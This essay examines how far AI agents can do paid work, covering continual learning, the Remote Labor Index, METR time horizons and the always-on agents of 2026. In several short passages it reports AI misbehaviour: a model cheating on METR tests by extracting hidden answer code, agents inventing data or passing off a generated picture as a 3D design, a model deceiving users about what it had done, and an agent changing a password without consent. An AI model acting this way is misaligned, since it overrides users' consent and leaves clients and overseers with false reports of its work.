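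Retrieval avoids some of this loss by keeping the original documents. The software stores them outside the window, searches them by keyword or similarity of meaning when a task begins, and adds the best matches to the prompt. This works well if the task contains something to search for. An agent asked about rent will find the bookshop's lease. But the February bank statement shows no rent payment, so nothing in the task points to the lease unless the agent already knows that rent is due, which a bookkeeper who did January's accounts would remember.

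The stored skills that Zhang and colleagues describe record how to do a task, including the order in which to use tools, what to check and how to recover from errors. After closing the accounts in January, an agent could save the procedure and follow it in February. A skill can also contain a working program, which has an advantage over the saxophone teacher's instructions because it will match payments to invoices the same way every time. That consistency helps with regular work. But if the bank changes the layout of its statements, or the January procedure contained a mistake, the agent may repeat an error every month until somebody notices.

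None of these methods changes which tasks are easy for the model. They work best when someone can write down what an experienced worker knows, as is often possible in bookkeeping and programming. They work less well for judging which moment of a two-hour interview will interest Patel's audience, though notes may help with that more than he expected. According to an advertisement in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), his team now uses an agent that suggests clips based on a file of his preferences. The agent's maker paid for the advertisement, and Patel still reviews the suggestions.

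Benchmarks of office work rarely run long enough to show whether an agent improves by keeping notes. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept notes, but they did so while researchers attacked them, not while doing a steady job. A better test would have an agent close six consecutive months of accounts twice, once keeping its notes and once with the notes erased every month. If the agent needed fewer corrections by the sixth month only when it kept its notes, the notes would explain the difference. The model would have to stay the same throughout, because an upgrade could also reduce the number of corrections.

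### Why can new training damage old abilities?

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a year of one firm's corrected accounts. The firm then uses the new version until the next round of fine-tuning. In principle, the model could learn things from the examples that nobody can write down.

The same weights serve many abilities at once, so training on a new task can disrupt old ones. Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both set to 5. It answers an old question with *a* + *b*, which correctly gives 10. It answers a new question with *a* + 2*b*, which gives 15 instead of the correct 12. Ordinary training on the new question alone moves both weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, until *a* is 4.4 and *b* is 3.8. The new answer is now 12, but the old answer has dropped to 8.2.

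The model could have answered both questions correctly with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, but training did not find those values because it did not test the model on the old question. Similarly, training a large network on a bookshop's accounts can make it worse at translation or at following instructions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, but then they have to keep suitable old examples and pay to train on them again. Making only small changes to the model is safer but teaches it less. According to *When Memories Get Good*, a model trained while in use usually either forgets or gets so little useful data that it barely changes. Karpathy suggests adding extra weights for each user, which leaves the original weights untouched, so a firm could at least remove the added ones if they did harm.

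Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes the claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in being right, because they founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. They still have to show that the method works in systems as large as the leading language models.

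A small firm also produces little data to learn from. The bookshop closes its books only twelve times a year. Reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts at the same problem, and Karpathy complains that it wastes most of the information in them. If three attempts out of a hundred reach the right answer, training makes every step in those three more likely, including the mistakes. A bookkeeper can learn from closing January's books once because she can usually work out which step went wrong.

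Greenblatt thinks the difference between how people and AI learn is one of degree. In his view, people also learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, but they judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each attempt. AI is improving at both. If he is right, developers may be able to make AI learn usefully on the job by improving current methods, without discovering a new one.

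### Learning during use

The most ambitious substitute is to update the weights continually as the system works. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expects developers to start by fine-tuning a model on records of real work every week, then every day. In a reply to Patel, he gave a 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028. His date was four years earlier than Patel's because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. Patel finds it implausible that an AI that can't learn as well as a child could solve a problem researchers have failed to solve for decades. But Karpathy's agents already do useful research and programming without that ability, so AI doesn't have to learn as well as a child before it can help with research.

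Other researchers are divided. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more hopeful. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reviews recent research and argues that models that learn by updating their weights may be closer than most people assume.

A system that learns during use also has to select what to learn from. Reinforcement learning can be good at picking up facts that have changed, but unreliable feedback easily disrupts it. If the bookshop owner approves a wrong entry because she is in a hurry, the system may learn to make more entries like it. She can't find that behavior among billions of weights and delete it, as she could with a bad note.

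Personal weights are also expensive to run. A computer serves a model efficiently by handling many customers' requests at once, which works only if they all use the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to make full use of the hardware. A large company might generate that much traffic, but a single user with a fully separate set of weights could pay a hundred times as much for each answer. Small sets of extra weights would cost far less, but without them, the first AI employees that learn continuously might work only for large firms.

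### Could one model learn everyone's job?

Perhaps no single copy needs to learn. A developer could collect records from thousands of shops, train the next version of its model on them, and give every shop the result. The bookshop's agent would then improve with each new version, even though it had learned nothing from its own months in the shop.

This uses an advantage that AI has over people. A bookkeeper can't pass her experience directly to another, but once a developer has taught a model something, every copy has it. The teaching can also be very inefficient, because developers can use far more computation than a person does in a lifetime. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. He therefore expects AI to perform very well long before it learns as much from each example as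 a person does.

Patel accepts much of this. He thinks AI that could learn on the job would become extraordinarily capable by combining what its copies learned. He discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Beren Millidge in which specialised agents do their jobs and then bring their experience back to a central "hive mind" model. But Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot that was new, while the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't.

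Patel's main objection is that shared training can't teach a model what is particular to one workplace. Developers already pay for practice tasks that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that these tasks would be pointless if AI were about to learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if it isn't. This is too strict, because even a fast learner benefits from good training beforehand, and Patel agrees that it makes sense to teach common tools once. But he is right that no amount of shared training covers the landlord's habits or one laboratory's slides.

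For the bookshop, combining shared training with notes might be enough. The training would teach the model how publishers' invoices go wrong, and the notes would record that this landlord bills quarterly. Neither would supply local skill that nobody can write down, but a bookkeeper needs less of that than Patel's video editor does. A firm would also have to wait for the next version before its own experience improved the model, and it might not want a developer to train on its records at all. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow such training and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse.

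A system that could learn from doing a job might still lose it because of other faults. In September 2026, Patel asked three AI researchers for the most likely technical reason that the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Millidge named continual learning and a failure to generalise beyond what developers had trained for, though he thought it unlikely that superintelligence would take that long. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, pointed instead to poor judgment and to models' inability to check their own work well enough.

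## How much paid work can AI systems finish by themselves?

Poor judgment and weak self-checking also show up in work that ends after a few days, and such work is much easier to test than a permanent job. A freelance illustrator, for example, receives a brief, delivers the pictures and moves on to another client. She doesn't need to remember each client for months, so an AI that can't learn on the job could still compete with her. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI have built the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects of this kind.

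### 240 freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, for an average of $41 each. From these and a few other sources they selected 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages, 28.9 hours and $633, are much higher because some projects took more than 100 hours.

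An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among the evaluators. Mazeika and colleagues had also tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item and still deliver work below professional standard.

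In October 2025, Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reported that the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 freelance projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six projects, or 1.2% of the $143,991 paid for all 240, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

By July 2026, the highest completion rate on the index was 15.8%, set by Claude Fable 5, which completed about 38 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Fable 5, but both organisations that run the index publish 15.8%.

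Some of this increase probably came from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had at most an hour and a budget of $30 per project. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each draft, because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. But Opus 4.5 already had more time and better software than the first agents and scored only 3.75%, so much of the later improvement probably came from the models themselves.

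### What the failures look like

Scale AI analysed hundreds of failed submissions by the 2025 agents. The work was below professional quality in 45.6% of them and incomplete in 35.7%, with problems such as videos that ended early or empty folders. Files were corrupt or unusable in 17.6%, and the work was inconsistent in 14.8%, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next. The figures add up to more than 100% because one submission could fail in several ways.

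In one project, the agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and delivered two new images of rings, which did not match each other. The agents did better at making something new, such as a logo or a sound effect, than at changing something the client already had.

The work had improved a lot by July 2026. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety also shows Fable 5's animated advertisement for a tree-care company and its floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It judges that a client would not accept any of the three as finished work.

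GPT-5.5's bathroom project failed in a more worrying way. The client wanted realistic renders, which are pictures that software calculates from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 instead delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. Its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture might have approved the bathroom without realizing that it hadn't been designed.

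Hiring people to catch such problems is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether the AI's work would pass. The researchers adjusted it until its results for four older agents matched the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3%. Then they tried it on newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
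|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress, but it was a poor guide to how much of the work a client would accept. To find out that the bathroom picture was fake, someone has to open the 3D project in the right program and look at its shape, and agents are still weak at using such software. A firm that replaced its human reviewer with an AI might therefore miss the same faults that the AI worker could not avoid.

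A much higher score appeared in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published comparisons give Fable 5.2 an automation rate of 41.3%, against roughly 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If human evaluators applied the usual standard, Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of the 240 projects, a year after the best agent completed six. If an automated judge did the scoring and overestimated as much as the automated judge described above, human evaluators would have found a rate between 14% and 18%. Who did the scoring also matters because Anthropic, which published the comparison, sells Fable 5.2.

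Hinchcliffe points out that even if the 41.3% rate is right, it doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Hinchcliffe adds that the rate may not keep doubling about every three months, since it can't exceed 100%.

### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people take, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

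The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish or fail a two-hour task in five minutes. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this was true for these tasks. METR thought that agents failed more often because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked the knowledge for any one step.

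In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes.

The first figure is a lower bound because METR had too few tasks that take people longer than 16 hours. If a model solves most of the longest tasks in a test, the results can't show the task length at which it would fail half the time. The true figure might have been 20 hours or 60. METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

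### Why is the 80% horizon so much shorter?

Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks, much as a radioactive substance decays by half in each half-life. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5 to the power *t*/16, so the longest task it can complete with probability *p* is

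*t* = 16 × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2.

For *p* = 80%, this gives 16 × 0.223 / 0.693, or about 5.2 hours. Under this formula, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For *p* = 99%, the horizon is about 14 minutes, so an agent that completes half of its two-day tasks would be reliable enough for many employers only on tasks of about that length.

Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes, is shorter than this calculation predicts. It is at most 0.19 of the 50% horizon, and less if the 50% horizon is above 16 hours. The risk of failure per minute evidently varies. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, which may fail at some short tasks almost every time and complete some long ones easily.

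Suppose instead that one task in ten, whatever its length, needs something the model can't do, and that on the other nine the risk of failure is the same in every minute. If the 50% horizon is still 16 hours, the 80% horizon falls to about 3.2 hours, very close to METR's figure. The model couldn't reach a 99% success rate at any task length, because it would fail at a tenth of even the shortest tasks. Other explanations could also fit the two figures, but the example shows why one can't calculate a model's reliability from its 50% horizon alone.

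If an agent always fails at the same kinds of task, an employer can learn what they are and give them to people, but if it fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything. The *APEX-Accounting* results suggest that much of the failure is unpredictable, because models completed many more tasks correctly on at least one of eight attempts than on all eight. Consistency is improving on some work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its newest model found the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports on all five attempts for 62.5% of questions.

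Small failure rates add up over a month. An agent that does one three-hour task on each of 22 working days, with an 80% success rate, will fail four or five times on average and has less than a 1% chance of finishing the month without a failure. To have an 80% chance of a perfect month, it would need to succeed on about 99% of its tasks. Human employees make mistakes too, but they often notice them or ask for help before handing in the work, so their employer may never have to deal with those mistakes.

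### The trouble with measuring horizons in 2026

Cheating made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal how METR would test the final one. The measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how much cheating METR detected and whether it counted those attempts as successes, counted them as failures or excluded them.

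Cheating also matters outside tests, because GPT-5.5's bathroom picture and the extracted source code both look like success to a client who checks only the final result. A longer horizon is worth less to clients if some of the increase comes from getting past the check.

By November METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

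A likely reason is that software can check whether a program works, so developers can train models on millions of programming attempts. Nobody can automatically check whether a new test is worth running. Many decisions that employers pay experienced staff to make are also hard to check, or take months to prove right or wrong.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who use a chart of software tasks to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in real research work are much shorter than METR's trend suggests.

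### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety used the Remote Labor Index's records of how long each project took a professional to check whether METR's approach also works for freelance projects, and found that it doesn't. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models still couldn't do some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving video game, but they could finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes when a person would need hours.

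This doesn't contradict METR's results, because METR's tasks are much more alike. Within programming, a task that takes a person longer usually has more parts that must work together, so it is also harder for an AI. The freelance projects come from many professions, and a model's success depends more on what the work involves than on how long it takes a person. Animating a set of earbuds might take a person 60 hours because of its many small details, while someone with a trained ear can write down a melody in a few minutes.

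The two tests also give very different pictures of how much AI can do. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours across everything people do at a computer would complete more than half of all projects shorter than that. Half of the freelance projects took 11.5 hours or less, so its automation rate would be at least 25%. The highest rate in July 2026 was 15.8%. A claim that an AI can do "16-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without a description of the tasks.

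### Tasks that come with everything needed

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the Remote Labor Index with two other benchmarks of paid work. OpenAI built one of them, GDPval, from tasks in 44 occupations. The other, APEX-Agents, is by Mercor, the company behind *APEX-Accounting*.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
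|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Kind of work | Mostly design, video and other multimedia | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly research and writing |
| Where the tasks come from | Real freelance projects | Professionals invented them | Professionals invented them |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Who judges the work | Experts, who compare it with a person's | An AI, using a list of criteria | Experts, who compare it with a person's |
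| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote from a customer's request and a price list. In an APEX-Agents task, a lawyer decides whether information leaked from a company counts as personal data under European law. GDPval's 74% means that experts preferred the AI's work to the professional's in 60% of cases and rated the two equal in another 14%. The AI did worse on APEX-Agents even though those tasks are much shorter. This is further evidence that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty across different kinds of work.

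Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to make AI more useful. But they conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. An agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. It can't ask the client which of two designs she prefers, and the client never changes the requirements. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects that required interaction with the client, along with work whose value becomes clear only later, such as improving a website's search ranking.

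The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also provide only the files that the agent needs. An office worker usually has to find out which of several price lists is current and whether the firm has promised a customer a discount. APEX-Agents is more realistic in this respect because its folders also contain duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. But none of the three benchmarks tests whether an agent can take account of a company's wider policies and plans.

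Brand and Burnham expect that if AI mastered such tasks, people would spend less time doing them and more time planning, delegating and checking. Programmers had already begun to work this way with coding agents. Such an AI would be an assistant for separate tasks rather than a drop-in replacement for an employee.

Epoch later tried AI on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had agents gather the context for each task themselves and judged the results by the same standards as human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% on the scoring criteria. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to both, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation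 that mostly does research, so other employers might get different results. But these tests are closer to an ordinary job than the three benchmarks are, and they support Brand and Burnham's conclusion even though the models are much more capable than those of February.

### How agents work differently from people

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI agents went about the same 16 tasks, whereas most benchmarks compare only the finished work. The tasks included checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a logo. The researchers hired three people for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their keystrokes, mouse movements and screens. They also recorded four agent setups, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus. Software grouped the thousands of small actions into steps such as "create the slide deck", so that the researchers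 could compare the people's steps with the agents'.

The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even when they could have used a mouse and a screen. This makes sense for attendance records, because a program can reliably add up a thousand entries. But the agents also wrote programs for visual work. A person designing a logo moves a shape, looks at it and moves it again, while an agent might write code that specifies every shape and then run it. If the agent can't see the result well, it may miss overlapping letters that a person would spot immediately.

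The agents' work was worse than people's, and the agents sometimes hid their failures. When they couldn't complete a step, some invented data to make the result look plausible. Others couldn't read a file they had been given, so they used a different one they found online. GPT-5.5 still did something similar in 2026 with its bathroom picture. An employee who can't open a file normally tells someone, so a manager who relies on that may trust an agent's polished report because it mentions no problems.

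But the agents were 88% to 97% faster than people and cost 90% to 96% less. People used AI tools in about a quarter of their own activities. Those who used AI to help with steps of their usual method became 24.3% more efficient, but those who let it do whole parts of the work became 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and repair the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should do the steps that are easy to program and people should do the rest.

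The study used agents from 2025, and models have since become much better at reading images and using software, so its figures for speed and quality are out of date. Agents may keep solving problems by programming, because that is often a good way for a machine to work. This means an AI could become very good at a job without doing it the way an employee does, and firms might have to change how they supervise it.

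### What would a perfect score show?

An agent that passed every project in the Remote Labor Index could do a week's skilled work from start to finish, use the necessary software and deliver something worth paying for. It could replace freelancers on many such projects. Firms could also split some of their employees' work into similar projects, and might then need fewer employees.

But it could still be a prompt-driven tool, because it would start when a client sent a brief and stop when it delivered the result. Suppose the bookshop owner commissions a poster for a reading. Before the agent starts, she has decided to invite the author, chosen a date that suits her customers and realised that last year's poster didn't attract anyone under 40. Afterwards, she sees whether people come. The agent can make an excellent poster without initiative or any memory of last year, but an employee who ran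 the shop's events would need both.

A low score is also weaker evidence against an AI worker than it seems, because Mazeika and colleagues compare each agent with a specialist in every field. No single person could design jewellery, arrange songs, draw floor plans and animate advertisements to that standard. Most bookkeepers would probably complete fewer than 15.8% of the projects, yet they hold jobs. Whether an AI could be a bookkeeper depends on how well it keeps accounts month after month, and the bookshop owner can learn little about that from its failure to model a bathroom.

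For now, the cost of finding the good work may matter as much as the success rate. If Fable 5 had spent its whole $150 budget on every project in July, each project that passed would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The real cost was probably lower, since many projects used less than the full budget. But the client would also have had to pay someone to find the one in six that was good enough, and would still have needed a freelancer for the other five.

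## Are the always-on agents launched in 2026 tools or workers?

Commercial agents used to start from a user's request, as freelancers start from a client's brief. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that users started all of that agent's tasks, but that future agents should act "without you having to even ask". In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released agents meant to do this. They store memories, keep working between a user's messages and sometimes start jobs nobody requested.

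### Claude Tag

Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026 for companies that use Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), an employee starts a job by writing "@Claude" and a request in a channel, a chat room for one team or subject. The agent splits the job into stages, works through them with the tools the company has connected, and posts the result in the same conversation. Everyone in the channel shares one agent, so a colleague can see what it is doing and continue where the last person left off.

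The agent can also start work without a request. If a company switches on "ambient" behaviour, the agent posts information it judges useful and follows up on discussions that stopped unresolved. It can schedule tasks for itself and continue a project for days. It remembers what happens in its channels, but administrators can keep those memories separate, so what it learns from the sales team doesn't reach the engineers.

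Anthropic's announcement describes limits that administrators set in advance on tools, data and spending, rather than a list of actions that each need approval. Administrators can also read a log of what the agent did and who requested it.

### Dots

OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September, are personal assistants that can also work for a team. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that each dot had its own cloud computer and browser, ran on the model GPT-6 Astra and could pass parts of a job to other agents. OpenAI first offered dots only on its more expensive plans, then extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December.

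A dot works on requests, recurring duties and problems it finds in the apps its user has connected. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI says dots in finance teams gather each department's budget at month-end and flag discrepancies, leaving staff more time to find out why the numbers don't match.

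Users have to approve every purchase, and OpenAI says dots also check with them before other important actions. Users can add their own rules. Since December, they have also had a screen that lists what the dot is doing, what it is watching and what it has finished, and lets them stop a task.

A dot can draw on its user's earlier ChatGPT conversations, as Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills* reports, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that dots learn from feedback. But Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* found that users can't delete individual memories. They can ask a dot not to use a piece of information, but they must delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained. If a dot stored a mistake about the bookshop's rent, the owner's only option short of deleting it would be to correct it,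 as she would correct an employee, without knowing whether the correction would last.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic's *Release notes* date the preview of Claude Duet to 21 October and call Duet a "proactive agent". Anthropic built it for professionals and small-business owners, and at first admitted only paying subscribers in the United States from a waiting list. Duet runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's phone is off. It starts with the memories, skills and connected apps the user already had in Claude.

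Each morning Duet sends a short briefing on what needs attention. During the day it checks the connected accounts. For example, it might find an unpaid invoice and draft a reminder before anyone asks (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*).

ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Duet asks before it "sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document, or deletes anything". Some actions, such as trading securities and moving money between accounts, are off limits even if the user would approve them, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. Duet's user is mostly an approver on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

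Meta's Muse, released on 8 September, is a consumer product. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and that about a quarter used it on any given day. Muse is free, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta will therefore earn more if Muse finds things for its users to buy, a conflict of interest that would make an employer wary of a human worker.

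### What makes an agent "proactive"?

Duet checks its user's accounts every few hours because, as Anthropic explains in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, constant checking would use up the subscriber's allowance much faster. Its initiative therefore begins with a timer. A check probably goes roughly like this:

1. The timer goes off, and the scaffold collects new messages and other changes from the connected accounts.
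2. The scaffold places them in the context window, together with Anthropic's standing instructions, the user's preferences and any relevant memories.
3. The model picks out what seems to matter, which may be nothing.
4. If an invoice is overdue, the model might look up earlier e-mails from that customer and draft a reminder.
5. The user approves the draft, changes it or ignores it.

Every run of the model still begins with a prompt, so in this sense no AI of this kind will ever be unprompted. But a bookkeeper also responds to e-mails, a calendar and whatever her employer told her on her first day. She shows initiative when those leave her to work out what needs doing, and the same test can apply to an agent. The bookshop owner could give it any of these instructions:

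- "Every Friday, remind customers whose invoices are more than 30 days late." She has chosen both the problem and the response, and ordinary accounting software could do the job.
- "Warn me about customers who may not pay." She has chosen the problem, but the agent has to decide what counts as a warning sign.
- "Look after the shop's finances." The agent has to work out what the problems are.

The same timer could start both prompted and unprompted work, so the distinction between them is still useful only if it refers to who chose the task rather than what started the software. Duet's morning briefing doesn't show initiative just by arriving every day without a request, but its contents might. If the briefing warns the owner that an insurance policy is about to lapse, and she has never mentioned insurance, the agent has found the problem itself.

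The agents in *Agents of Chaos* also had a timer and a broad instruction, yet they rarely organised their own work. Dots and Duet use newer models, and how much initiative they show depends largely on how well those models judge what matters.

### What a scheduled check can miss

Suppose Duet checks every four hours and a supplier sends an e-mail that needs an answer within one hour. If the e-mail could arrive at any time with equal likelihood, Duet has a one-in-four chance of seeing it in time. Hourly checks would always catch it, but they would use four times as much of the subscriber's allowance, and most might find nothing. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the computing power that dots need as one reason for offering them to few subscribers at first. A chatbot uses computing power only when someone wants an answer, but an always-on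 agent also uses it to check whether there is anything to do. Developers therefore have a reason to limit how much their agents do unprompted, even if the models are good at taking initiative.

The model's judgement also has to be very accurate, because most of what arrives doesn't matter. Suppose two of the 200 messages and changes in a day need the owner's attention. An agent that flags 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others will send her about 12 alerts a day, of which only about two will matter. She would soon stop reading them. If it wrongly flags only 0.5%, she will get about three alerts a day, and about two of them will matter. Anthropic says it is still testing Duet's judgement about when to message people, and users can choose the topics and how often they hear about them.

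Some problems produce no message. Claude Tag can revive a stalled discussion, and a dot can flag a sales deal that has gone quiet, because an earlier message shows that something is unfinished. No earlier message shows that the bookshop's February rent entry is missing, so an agent that looks only at what has changed will miss the problem unless it can tell from its notes or January's accounts that there should be an entry.

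### How much do approval steps hold the agents back?

Employees often need approval to spend money, but few need it for every e-mail. If Duet chases 20 publishers for missing invoices, the owner has to read at least 20 drafts. Reading a draft might take her one minute and writing an e-mail five, so she would save 80 minutes out of 100. But if she goes away for a week without her phone, Duet can't send any of the e-mails.

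Developers have a commercial reason to interrupt their users less. OpenAI says the December version of dots is less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given. This is convenient, but the model has to judge what an earlier permission covers. An owner who approved a polite reminder to one publisher in January may not have meant to approve a sharper one in February.

ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps leave more of that choice to the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that people can allow an action once, allow future low-risk actions or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. Members of company-managed workspaces don't get that last option. A sole trader can therefore give an agent more freedom than an employee of a large firm. Some people will probably choose permanent approval, as many OpenClaw users did.

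An owner who approves fewer actions in advance has to rely more on seeing what the agent did. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent manages work across thousands of connected apps* notes that users of the Duet preview can't watch it work in its browser or take over from it. They may have to rely on the agent's own report, which can be false. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it launched dots, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI said dots would instead use GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend.

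Asking first also fails if the agent doesn't recognise that an action needs permission. Clubic's *Claude Duet, l’agent IA d’Anthropic qui prépare vos journées de travail* reports that Meta's Muse changed a tester's password without consent before its launch.

### Who checks the work?

Anthropic's staff have used Claude Tag for months, and *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes three of them. The company chose these cases to promote its product, but they show in some detail what work people still do.

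Hema Thanki, who works in product marketing, needed a customer document based on a long and slightly tense Slack discussion. Claude produced a draft in about two minutes. Thanki then asked whether it was all correct, gave Claude two official sources, and noticed that it had worked from an incomplete copy of the discussion. After four versions and about 45 minutes, the document was ready for a product manager to review. If each version took Claude two minutes, an infinitely fast model would have saved her eight of those 45 minutes. As Gwern described, the human part of a job sets its minimum time. Without Thanki's part, though, the document would have had the wrong emphasis.

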